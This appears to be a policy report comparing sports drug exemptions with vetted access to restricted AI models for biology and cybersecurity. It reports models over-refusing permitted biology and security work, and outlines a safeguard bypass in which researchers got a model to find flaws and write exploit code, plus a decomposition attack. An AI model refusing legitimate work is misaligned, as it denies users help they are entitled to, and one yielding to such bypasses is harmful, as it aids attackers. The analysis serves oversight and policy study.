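| Daybreak Red | OpenAI | Stronger verification; details not stated | Intended use in authorised testing | Blue not stated as a condition; GPT-6 Cyber requires Red | Not stated | Close monitoring | Appeal not stated |
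| OpenAI biology research | OpenAI | Identity, affiliation and authority to apply | Purpose that fits the institution; approved uses | Not stated | Not stated | Customer oversees access and reports misuse | Appeal not stated |
| OpenAI life science special access | OpenAI | Existing service agreement; other checks not stated | Nature of the intended use | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI monitors for abuse | Appeal not stated |
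| GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI; institution controls individual access | Government ID and business information | Beneficial research; approved need for each user | Not stated | Not stated | Institution's own controls; OpenAI's monitoring not stated | Possible later access; appeal not stated |
| Rosalind Biodefense | OpenAI | Not stated | Detailed project proposal | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Submit a revised proposal; appeal not stated |

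## What has gone wrong so far with vetted access to AI?

Like a classifier, a company that vets its users can wrongly admit someone or turn away someone with legitimate work to do. The best-known case of wrongful admission involved people who never applied for access.

### The outsiders who reached Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could strengthen their security before a wider release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person, and according to SiliconANGLE (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

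*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a group of users combined one member's access as an Anthropic contractor with information from an earlier data leak at another company to guess where Anthropic kept Mythos. They were still using the model when Bloomberg published its report, up to three weeks later.

The unauthorized users gave Mythos harmless tasks and did not use it for cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The claim comes from an unnamed Bloomberg source, but it is plausible, since requests for help with hacking were most likely to attract Anthropic's attention.

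Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems and had no indication that the activity had spread further. The wording suggests that Anthropic may have learned of the intrusion from journalists, as sports officials often did with doubtful exemptions. It is hard to find a public account of when the group lost access or what Anthropic changed afterwards.

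Stricter proof of need would not have prevented this, because no reviewer was misled by an application from the group. The nearest equivalent in sport is an athlete who takes pills from the bag of a teammate with a valid exemption.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports him. If 3,000 people each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking access, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. Anthropic's later limit of 75 users per organisation in its Red Team tier reduces the risk at any one company, but 40 companies with 75 users each would still total 3,000 people.

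Lindner also concluded that if a random forum could breach the model, China must already have done so. That is much more speculative. One of the group's members was a contractor, so its success shows little about what an intelligence service could do without one.

### Misuse by approved users

None of these reports identifies an approved user who misused restricted access, and neither does *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO* (Johnson, 2026), which describes the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. The filing acknowledges that security researchers and others have used Anthropic's models to exploit flaws in other companies' systems, "at times in connection with authorized bug bounty programs". So some of these attacks may have been unauthorised, but the passage doesn't specify whether the people involved had vetted access.

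The lack of a named case is poor evidence that no approved user has done harm. A penetration tester who attacks a system without permission sends much the same requests as one who has permission, so Anthropic's monitors could easily miss the attack. If they noticed it, Anthropic could close the account without telling anyone.

According to Johnson, Anthropic also warns in the filing that there is "no assurance" its safeguards or "access regimes" will prove adequate. Companies list almost every risk in filings like this, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that the vetting has failed. Anthropic's admission that it has gone ahead with projects despite "known limitations or gaps in our defenses" is more informative because it describes something the company has already done.

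### Biologists and the 85% figure

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked, and received the complaints it expected. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task after a harmless request. Even after the August update, one observer joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

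In Anthropic's own testing, the update led to about 85% fewer biology "fallbacks", in which the weaker Opus 5 answers instead. For the update, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted biology, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples.

The 85% reduction is an average, and the improvement was very uneven. If 100 biology requests triggered a fallback before the update, and ten of them came from professional research that Anthropic meant to keep blocking, the 15 that still trigger one would be those ten and five others. Fallbacks on harmless everyday questions would drop from 90 to five, or by 94%. The professionals would gain nothing, and would now account for two-thirds of the remaining fallbacks.

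Anthropic counts a false positive when its classifier blocks something outside the restricted topics, which include professional virology. If Fable 5 turns away a vaccine researcher, her request therefore does not count as a false positive, though it would if the term covered any legitimate request that a company blocks. Exemptions are meant for researchers like her, and Anthropic's definition makes them easy to overlook, because a company could bring its false-positive rate close to zero without helping them.

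Anthropic did not publish a matching figure for how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. It checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, which is a weaker assurance than a figure would be.

Professional biologists also had to wait for a way to apply. On 7 August, two months after the release, Anthropic was still promising to develop one, and by the end of that month it had enrolled the first participants in its life sciences program. The IOC banned diuretics and beta-blockers in 1985 and did not approve criteria for exemptions until 1991. Anthropic's delay was under three months, but that is long for a product it replaces several times a year.

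OpenAI's standard safeguards can also create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work, as the company acknowledges on the page for its special access program.

### False alarms in security work

Security workers have had the same problem. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (April 2026) describes how Anthropic's new cyber safeguards interrupted its author, who had asked Claude to look for interesting patterns in a software project. The post argues that AI agents greatly speed up red teams' work, so a block slows them down considerably.

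In September, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped answering Sebastian van de Meer, a German IT security blogger, in the middle of a coding session, and the older Opus 4.8 took over. A message on his screen said that the safeguards "can sometimes flag non-cybersecurity work". Van de Meer (2026) explains in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. A user can therefore trigger a block without typing anything suspicious, for instance by opening a file that contains an old exploit.

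These two individual complaints don't show how often false alarms happen, since people whom a safeguard never interrupts rarely write about it. But Anthropic confirms the general pattern in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which says that the company's generally available models "block most cyber work" and that it is still trying to reduce false positives in secure coding.

Anthropic warns on the program's help page that even approved users may find legitimate work blocked. In an earlier version of the page, under the heading "Appeals", it gave the same warning and also wrote that it expected to decline some eligible applications incorrectly. The current page omits the second statement. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting wrongful refusals in advance, but it didn't estimate how many there would be.

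In June 2026, AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" over covert limits on what Fable 5 could do, and the company reversed course (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Covert limits are worse for honest users than visible blocks. A user who sees a block can reword the request or apply for access, but one who doesn't know about a limit may blame her own work for a poor answer and will never think of asking for an exemption.

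### Needs that the rules don't consider

Some people can't get access however well they document their need, because they fail a condition unrelated to it.

| Applicant | Obstacle | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Security researcher on Claude's free plan | Anthropic's cyber program covers only paid plans | A subscription |
| Independent researcher who writes exploits | Only organisations can apply for Red Team Access | Joining or founding an organisation |
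| Testing firm founded six months ago, without accreditation | A firm without accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for a year | Accreditation, a recent credit for reporting a flaw, or six more months |
| Company that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service | Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of suspicious activity | An exemption from data retention |
| Virologist whose university has no service agreement with OpenAI | OpenAI's special access program requires one | An agreement |

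Most of these conditions have a sensible purpose, because an organisation can control its testers' devices and check their backgrounds, while a lone researcher works unsupervised. But an athlete can apply for a TUE without belonging to a rich club, and an independent researcher may have found more serious flaws than a bank's entire team.

The Bedrock rule shows how quickly such conditions can change. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an application form from the program's early months, excluded organisations under a zero data retention arrangement. By October, Bedrock customers could join only if they had a data retention exemption, though their need for the model was the same under both rules.

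The role of nationality is harder to assess. Anthropic's program page lists no excluded countries, but the company reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government. In June 2026, the government showed how much a user's nationality could matter.

### How export controls cut off approved users

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of American export control powers of this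 kind.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

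If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new, and the order was out of proportion to the danger. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It also reports that government researchers who tested its safeguards agreed they were extremely strong. The government published much less of its own reasoning. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

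The order was especially hard on the approved users of Mythos 5. They lost their access because the government was worried that the public could get past Fable's safeguards, even though Anthropic had deliberately given these defenders a version with fewer safeguards.

Vetting did help some Mythos 5 users regain access sooner. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while the restrictions on Fable 5 remained. Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, returned first because Anthropic and the government knew who would use it. But the approval covered only American organisations. When the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners.

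The Commerce Department dropped the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models for testing and to report serious bypasses quickly. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after nearly three weeks. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its model GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

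Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and argued that officials should block a model only through a transparent and fair legal process. That is reasonable, but people who apply to Anthropic for vetted access could make a similar demand, since the company doesn't promise to explain its refusals.

The episode also left ordinary users with more false alarms. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but admitted that it would flag harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic had already given Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than any earlier model, deliberately blocking more requests that were probably harmless to miss fewer harmful ones.

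A company therefore faces much worse consequences for missing a bypass than for blocking honest users. One reported bypass, which Anthropic says did no harm, led to its best models going offline within days, while months of wrongly blocked biology questions led to jokes and complaints. Even a company that wants to help scientists will tend to block too much under these conditions, which will make honest users depend more on exemptions.

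### Approval as an advertisement

Athletes usually want to keep an exemption private because rivals may take it as a sign of cheating, but security companies have started to announce theirs. Cycode announced that it had joined Anthropic's program and gained access to Claude's "full dual-use capabilities". When Anthropic accepted the security company ArmorCode in August 2026, a trade publication covered it as company news in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026). Fintable posted its approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (Anthropic, 2026), on its own website.

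None of this breaks an obvious rule or suggests that these companies lacked a need. But if customers come to treat approval as a mark of quality, security companies will have an incentive to seek it even if Claude never blocks their work. Reviewers will then see more applications from companies with little need, and will approve more of them even if their judgement is as good as before. Customers may also overestimate what the approval means. In its email to Fintable, Anthropic wrote that it had adjusted the safeguards for the uses Fintable described, but it did not certify that Fintable's products were secure.

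Announcing which companies have been approved may also help thieves choose whose employees to deceive. According to Johnson, Anthropic expects foreign governments and criminals to try harder to reach its latest models.

Publicity has one advantage over the secrecy of exemptions in sport. If a company boasts about its approval, a former client who knows that it does no security work can report it. An athlete's rivals can't report a suspicious exemption because they don't know it exists.

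A rise in approvals without a similar rise in use of the restricted capabilities would be a warning sign. Anthropic can see which approved organisations have never sent a request that the ordinary safeguards would have blocked. If many organisations fall into this group, they probably applied more for the status of being approved than for the capability.

### Pressure to decide quickly

Van de Meer seems to have applied for and received access on the same day Opus 5.5 interrupted him. This speed served an honest user very well, and his need may have been easy to verify. But a decision within hours leaves even less time to check an applicant's description than the two-day target Anthropic has since set for its lowest tier.

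Speed matters more in security than in most sport, because a defender who waits two weeks for access may be exposed to attack in the meantime. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to hurry, since any applicant it rejects or delays might go to OpenAI. Johnson reports that Anthropic stated in its filing that it must balance safety against "commercial objectives, competitive pressures, and stakeholder expectations". Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, told Johnson that the company has consistently put profit ahead of building safer AI, but he was talking about how fast Anthropic develops its models and gave no evidence about how it reviews applications.

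The delays in the Red Team tier are mildly reassuring. Anthropic has let high demand push reviews past its two-week target, when it could have cleared the queue by reading each file less carefully. Many applicants can use a lower tier while they wait, which also eases some of the pressure to rush. If applications double and the number of reviewers doesn't, either the queue grows or each file gets half the time. So a sudden fall in waiting times would be good news only if Anthropic had hired more reviewers or found a faster way to check evidence.

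Cycling shows the risk of approving exemptions too easily. At the 1999 Tour de France, one official authorised all 26 riders' certificates. Such approval is fast and keeps everyone in the race happy, at least for a while.

### What outsiders can find out

The International Testing Agency and baseball publish counts of exemptions without naming the athletes. By contrast, outsiders can name several companies approved for Anthropic's cyber program, because those companies advertise their approval, but the program page doesn't give the number of applications, approvals, refusals or withdrawals.

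Anthropic's published figures are mostly about its classifiers, such as the 85% fall in biology fallbacks and the 99% success rate against the Amazon technique. They cover how the ban works, but not how well Anthropic chooses whom to exempt. Because Anthropic has not published even a total, outsiders cannot tell whether the wrongful refusals it expects affect a handful of companies or hundreds.

AI companies could publish more revealing figures than sport does. A TUE committee never hears from athletes who give up before applying, like the 7% of elite Danish athletes whom administrative hurdles had put off. Anthropic's systems record each blocked request, so for many accounts the company could count the users who are blocked repeatedly and never apply. It could also ask independent biologists to judge a random sample of blocked requests, with the users' permission, and publish the share that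 came from legitimate research.

Regulators may get some of this information first, as Congress did with baseball's figures. According to Johnson, the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, formally demanded more information from Anthropic in October 2026 on the safety and security of its products.

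## Where does the comparison between doping and AI misuse break down?

An athlete with an undeserved exemption may take a medal from a rival, but a user who wrongly gets expert help with dangerous pathogens could, in the worst case, start an epidemic. Exemption rules in sport work partly because some mistakes are tolerable, and AI companies may not be able to copy those rules where mistakes would do far more harm.

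### Harm that no one can undo

Sports officials can repair part of the damage from a bad exemption by disqualifying the cheat and correcting the results. The correction often comes late, and the rightful winner never gets to stand on the podium, but the damage is limited because each event awards a fixed number of medals.

Biological harm has no such limit. In *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that the 1918 influenza virus killed over 50 million people, and that thousands of skilled people can now make infectious viruses from synthetic DNA they can buy. AI may increase that number. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deterrence by Resilience* that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are giving new actors abilities that only state programmes once had.

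The harm from a cyberattack is often only partly reversible. A victim can often restore files from a backup and fix the flaw, but cannot make stolen information secret again, as WADA could not with the athletes' medical records after the Fancy Bears leak.

### Measuring need and limiting the benefit

The doctors who tested Olympic athletes for asthma could measure how far an athlete's breathing fell after exercise, and a 10% fall was enough to qualify. No instrument measures whether a virologist needs a better AI model. A reviewer can confirm that her project exists and is funded, but must judge whether the work needs the restricted help.

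This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. Committees in sport also rely on judgement when they assess ADHD, and nobody could measure what atenolol did to the Austrian shooter's aim. An AI company can also safely test the permitted alternative by putting the virologist's questions to a weaker model and having an expert compare the answers, whereas the shooter could not safely stop her medicine.

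Research needs also change faster than most chronic illnesses, so an exemption tied to a fixed research plan would soon be out of date. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates American laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, approved 677 new or modified work objectives in 2024, about three for each of its 230 registered institutions.

The hardest rule to transfer is the one that limits an athlete's benefit to a return to normal health, because research has no equivalent of normal health. A scientist wants a powerful model because it may let her do something nobody has done before, and a rule that limited her to what she could achieve without it would defeat the purpose of giving her access. An AI company can restrict which organisms she asks about or which systems a security tester attacks, but those restrictions don't limit how much the user gains from the help.

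### Copies, numbers and money

If an athlete gives a teammate one of her pills, she has one fewer, and a urine test may still detect the drug in him. A user who shares an AI model's answer keeps a copy, and so does everyone who receives it. Withdrawing the user's access prevents new answers but doesn't retrieve the old ones. Access can also spread, as it did when outsiders gained access to Mythos with the help of one contractor's account.

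The number of applicants may also be much larger. The International Testing Agency receives about a thousand applications a year, which would take one reviewer about half a working year at an hour each. At the same pace, 100,000 applications a year would need more than fifty full-time reviewers. AI companies have not published their totals, but far more people probably write software or do biology for a living than compete at a level where they need a TUE.

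An AI company earns money from the customers it approves, whereas a TUE committee normally earns nothing by approving an athlete, although its members may want their country to win. The company also has strong reasons to be careful, since misuse could bring lawsuits or another government order like the one that took Fable 5 offline. But the revenue arrives every month, while a disaster might never happen and would mostly hurt people outside the company.

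### What a company can see

AI use is easier to monitor than drug use in sport. Drug testers see only occasional samples, but an AI company can log every request, compare it with the approved purpose and stop an answer before the user has read it. If the wheat biologist with access for plant research starts asking about human viruses, the company could find out within seconds.

An AI company can see only what happens on its own systems. It can't tell what a biologist does in her laboratory with an answer that looked harmless, and a user can divide a suspicious project among several companies so that each sees only part of it. The company's monitoring advantage also shrinks if a customer is exempt from data retention or if someone steals the model and runs it elsewhere.

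### When is access worth the risk?

A simple model, which extends the earlier arithmetic from a single request to a whole program, shows how these differences interact. Let

- *N* be the number of applicants
- *p* the share who are malicious
- *c* the chance that vetting catches a malicious applicant
- *h* the chance that access leads a malicious user who gets through to cause harm he could not otherwise have caused
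- *L* the size of that harm
- *B* the benefit to each legitimate user

Assume for now that vetting approves every legitimate applicant. The expected value of the program is then

*N*[(1 − *p*)*B* − *p*(1 − *c*)*hL*].

The first term is the benefit from honest users. The second is the harm from malicious users who pass the vetting. The program breaks even when the two are equal:

(1 − *p*)*B* = *p*(1 − *c*)*hL*.

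Solving for *c* gives the share of malicious applicants that vetting has to catch:

*c* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*B* / (*phL*).

A negative result means the program is worthwhile even if vetting catches nobody. All the numbers below are invented. In the sports-like case, a "malicious" applicant is an athlete who wants the drug but doesn't need it.

| | Sports-like case | Catastrophic case |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants (*N*) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
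| Share who are malicious (*p*) | 5% | 0.01% |
| Chance that vetting catches them (*c*) | 60% | 90% |
| Chance that access leads to harm (*h*) | 50% | 1% |
| Harm (*L*) | $20,000 | $1 trillion |
| Benefit per legitimate user (*B*) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total expected benefit | $9.5 million | about $100 million |
| Total expected harm | $200,000 | $1 billion |
| Catch rate needed to break even | none | about 99% |

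In the sports-like case, 50 applicants are dishonest, 20 of them get through and 10 change a result. The benefit is still almost 50 times the harm. Even with no vetting, the exemption would be worth having until half the applicants were cheats. But that many might well apply if nobody checked, so a TUE committee may be useful mainly because it deters cheats from applying. The fall in applications after the IOC demanded airway tests is consistent with this.

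In the catastrophic case, a committee that would be excellent by the standards of sport isn't nearly good enough. Only one applicant in 10,000 is malicious, vetting catches nine out of ten such people, and 99 in 100 of those who get through do no harm. For every 10,000 applicants, that still leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a trillion dollars. The expected loss is a billion dollars, ten times what the program gains.

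A company would struggle to show that it had reached a 99% catch rate. It could send its reviewers realistic applications from invented criminals, but they would have to catch about 300 in a row before it could be reasonably confident. The estimate of *p*, the share of applicants who are malicious, matters just as much, and nobody knows it well. If one applicant in 100,000 is malicious, a 90% catch rate is enough, but if one in 1,000 is, the company needs 99.9%.

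In the model, real-time monitoring and proof of need might also help. Monitoring lowers *h*. If it stops nine in ten of the remaining attempts at harm, the required catch rate falls from 99% to 90%, and the program roughly breaks even. Proof of need raises *B*. If reviewers admit only people whose work gains $200,000 from access, the benefit is twice the expected harm at the original catch rate of 90%, even though the reviewers are no better at spotting criminals. This is the best argument for asking about need as well as identity. But the argument fails if malicious applicants are as good as honest ones at describing valuable projects, because honest people with modest projects would then drop out and *p* would rise.

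Stricter vetting can also turn away honest applicants, which the formula leaves out. If a new check turns away half of them, the benefit halves, and the program then has to catch 99.5% of malicious applicants to break even. A check that catches a few more malicious applicants can therefore make the program worse.

The number of applicants, *N*, drops out of the break-even condition because it multiplies both benefit and harm. But a larger *N* raises the chance of at least one catastrophe, from about 0.1% with 10,000 applicants to nearly 10% with a million. Many people would reject a program with a one-in-ten chance of causing a pandemic even if its expected benefits exceeded its expected harms, and an expected-value model can't settle whether they are right.

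The company also faces a smaller *L* than the public does, because a firm worth $100 billion can't lose a trillion. If it earned the full $10,000 from each legitimate user and counted only its own losses, it would break even at a catch rate of 90%, while the public would need 99%. The company could therefore stop short of the rate the public needs without being greedy or careless. This seems to me a stronger reason for outside review than anything in the history of sport, where a bad exemption rarely hurts anyone outside the sport.

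Finally, the exemption system used in sport treats honest users as harmless. That is nearly true of athletes, but an honest scientist can have an accident. According to GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (2026), laboratory accidents are frequent but usually do limited damage, while deliberate misuse is rarer and often more severe. US figures for 2024 fit this pattern. Registered laboratories reported no thefts of dangerous pathogens or toxins but 273 releases, a category that includes workers' exposure, and none of the releases made anyone ill. GovAI expects AI to bring more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories with no bad intentions. A test of need wouldn't reduce accidents, since a scientist can need a pathogen and still handle it badly, so GovAI proposes making biosafety certificates a condition of access to the riskiest models.

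### Closer precedents

Other fields also combine a general ban with exemptions for people who need them, and some involve greater dangers than sport does.

A doctor in the United States needs a medical licence and a Drug Enforcement Administration registration to prescribe an opioid such as oxycodone. These checks cover her qualifications and record. She then decides which patients need the drug, and the law requires each prescription to serve a legitimate medical purpose. No committee reviews each prescription first, so the system can handle very large numbers of patients. Anthropic's Red Team tier works in much the same way, because Anthropic approves a testing firm once and leaves it to judge each job.

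This arrangement is weak because one bad doctor can approve thousands of bad requests. Around 2010, Florida had many "pill mills", clinics where licensed doctors sold opioid prescriptions, often for cash, to people with little or no medical need. The doctors had passed the checks and were paid by the people whose need they were supposed to judge. States have since built databases that show whether a patient is collecting the same drug from several doctors, which no single doctor could see.

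Companies that make synthetic DNA have a similar problem with customers who split their orders. The companies compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Members of one industry group, which together handle an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis, do this voluntarily. With the FBI's approval, Esvelt and his team ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies. Thirty-six sent fragments, which together were enough to make the virus. None of the companies could know that the others were supplying the missing parts. Wybitul's decomposition attack works the same way on an AI model.

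On 5 November 2026, the White House tightened the American rules on synthetic DNA. Recipients of federal life sciences money will have to buy it from certified suppliers when the policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, will verify the screening systems and try to defeat them. If a researcher breaks the rules, her whole institution can lose its funding.

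The DNA synthesis screening policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. According to the policy's preamble, responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. AI companies are in the same position, so DNA synthesis is a better guide than sport to how competition may affect vetting. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law that would bind the whole market. But industry support carries the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists this among the challenges for such rules.

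The registration system for dangerous pathogens comes closest to a test of need. A laboratory that wants to work with anthrax or Ebola must tell the Federal Select Agent Program which agents it will hold, what work it will do, where, and who will take part. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate, which the laboratory typically has to renew at least every three years. The law requires the laboratory to give access only to people it judges to have a "legitimate need". The FBI then searches its records for anything that legally bars those people from access.

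At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. During that year the program granted 4,210 new or renewed approvals and barred 18 people, seven because they were in the United States unlawfully. People who know they would fail probably don't apply, so the low number of refusals doesn't show that the check is weak. But a records search looks for disqualifying events in someone's past, and is unlikely to reveal what they plan to do.

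This system is also slow. One laboratory applied in 2019 and was not registered until 2024, and an AI company would have replaced its model many times in that period. The system is imperfect even at tracking physical material. In 2024, laboratories reported nine cases in which they could not account for a pathogen or toxin.

| Precedent | What someone checks | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to prescribe controlled drugs | The doctor's qualifications and record; the doctor then judges each patient's need | Florida's pill mills |
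| DNA synthesis screening | The sequence and the customer | 36 of 38 companies supplied fragments of the 1918 influenza virus |
| Registration for dangerous pathogens | The laboratory, the planned work and each person's record; the laboratory judges who needs access | Nine losses in 2024 |

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. After a seven-year investigation, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland.

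Ivins would have passed almost any test of need. He had worked on anthrax for two decades, published more than 50 papers on it, and produced large quantities of spores so that colleagues could test vaccines on animals. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), genetic tests traced the spores in the letters to a flask of spores he had prepared for vaccine testing in 1997. Investigators also found that he had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing. He had not regularly done this before and could not explain why he did it then.

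The suggested motive is an even bigger problem for a test of need. The Justice Department thought Ivins feared that his vaccine programme would end, and the attacks revived it. If so, the project that justified his access also gave him a reason to misuse that access.

No court tested this case because Ivins died in July 2008 after an overdose, before prosecutors had charged him. Later that year, the FBI asked independent scientists to examine its methods, and the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with Ivins's flask but did not prove the link, partly because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. The review also found no scientific basis for estimating how much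 skill the sender needed, or whether the work took days or months. The Justice Department had ruled out other people partly for lack of ability and had treated a few late nights as significant, so this finding weakens both arguments.

The review took no position on Ivins's guilt and did not assess the emails, interviews and other evidence from the police investigation. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the review's members found the science "consistent with" the FBI's conclusions but less definitive than the FBI had stated. The FBI and the U.S. Department of Justice stood by their conclusion.

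The case is relevant to exemptions even if the FBI identified the wrong man. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists had isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and then shared among laboratories. No one has recorded another natural outbreak of the strain, so the sender was probably an authorised researcher or someone who had obtained it from one. The reviewers left another possibility open, because samples from an overseas site linked to a terrorist group had given inconsistent signs of Ames DNA.

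Examining Ivins himself more closely might have achieved more than any question about his work. According to Lawfare, a panel of mostly psychiatrists appointed by a federal judge later concluded that his long history of mental problems should have kept him away from dangerous pathogens. Yet the Army gave him a security clearance in 2004, a year after the registration system began, and withdrew his access to the Ames strain only in November 2007, after the FBI had searched his house, CBS News reported. The Army did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009.

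Screening for mental illness would be a crude remedy, though. Most people with a psychiatric history are not dangerous, and scientists might avoid treatment for fear of losing their jobs. Investigators who look for access and expertise can also suspect the wrong person. Early in the investigation, the FBI took a strong interest in another former researcher at the same laboratory, who had handled dangerous pathogens and prepared training material about anthrax sent by post, but it later cleared him.

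Monitoring how people use their access is more promising. Ivins's approved work used spores in liquid, while the letters contained a dry powder, and the Justice Department described drying as forbidden. An AI company that knew the limits of a vaccine project could flag a question about drying spores, even from its most trusted user, though an expert like Ivins might never have needed to ask.

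## What would a need-based exemption for biology or cyber help have to contain?

Bruce Ivins had a well-documented need to work with anthrax. If the FBI was right that he carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, an exemption for AI can't rely on proof of need alone. The four TUE criteria are still a good starting point, because each one blocks a different way of abusing an exemption. For AI, they would require that the applicant has a documented task, that the access granted provides no more capability than the task needs, that no weaker model or lower access tier would be adequate, and that the applicant didn't create the need by breaking rules.

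### The four criteria in AI terms

A diagnosis is useful evidence in sport because someone other than the athlete made it. For a virologist, the equivalent is a record that someone outside her group made before she applied, such as a biosafety committee's approval of her experiments or a funder's award letter. For a penetration tester, it is a signed contract naming the systems she may attack. Reviewers should check the dates and be suspicious of a contract that appears only after a refusal. Armstrong's backdated prescription should have raised the same suspicion.

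Exploratory work is hard to document, because a scientist often has to plan a project before anyone will fund or approve it. Medicine has a similar difficulty, and WADA lets an athlete use a banned substance for a necessary diagnostic investigation as well as for treatment. An AI company could give a scientist a few weeks' access for planning on a narrow range of topics, and ask for the usual records before extending it.

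The criterion on capability has to change more, since research has no equivalent of normal health. It can only limit which kinds of help the exemption covers. Wybitul suggests dividing the knowledge needed to work with a dangerous pathogen into obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and using specialised equipment, so that a company can control each part separately. A vaccine group that already has its virus doesn't need help obtaining it, so its exemption can leave that out.

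The most serious problem with applying sport's therapeutic use exemptions to AI is that even a narrow exemption limits only what the user can ask, not what she does with the answer. An exploit written to test one hospital's server will work on any server with the same unpatched software, and a method developed for one virus may work on its relatives.

The burden of proof should also change. Otherwise a scientist would be in the same position as the two shooters, because she would have to prove that a general-purpose model would tell her nothing beyond her task. It would be fairer if the reviewers wrote the narrowest exemption that covers the task and the applicant pointed out anything missing.

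The requirement that no adequate weaker model exists is the easiest to apply. However, WADA removed the equivalent rule in sport, about permitted alternatives, from the first draft of its 2027 standard and restored it only after strong objections. According to WADA's *2027 Code & IS Update Process*, most anti-doping organisations agreed that doctors don't usually consider permitted alternatives, but the rule could still help committees in some cases.

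An AI company can reasonably require applicants to try a weaker model first, because a failed request takes only a few minutes, whereas a failed treatment can harm an athlete. In cybersecurity, reviewers may only need to check whether the lower tier refuses. OpenAI described the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber as mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, not much more capable, and recommended it only for authorised work that the ordinary trusted tier still refused. In biology, the weaker model may answer badly instead of refusing, so an expert should compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

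The results would go out of date quickly, so an applicant's record of a refusal in May might prove little by July. *BioTIER* retested four leading models on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first test. GPT-5.5 refused 52% of the restricted biology questions, down from 67%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 74%, up from 46%.

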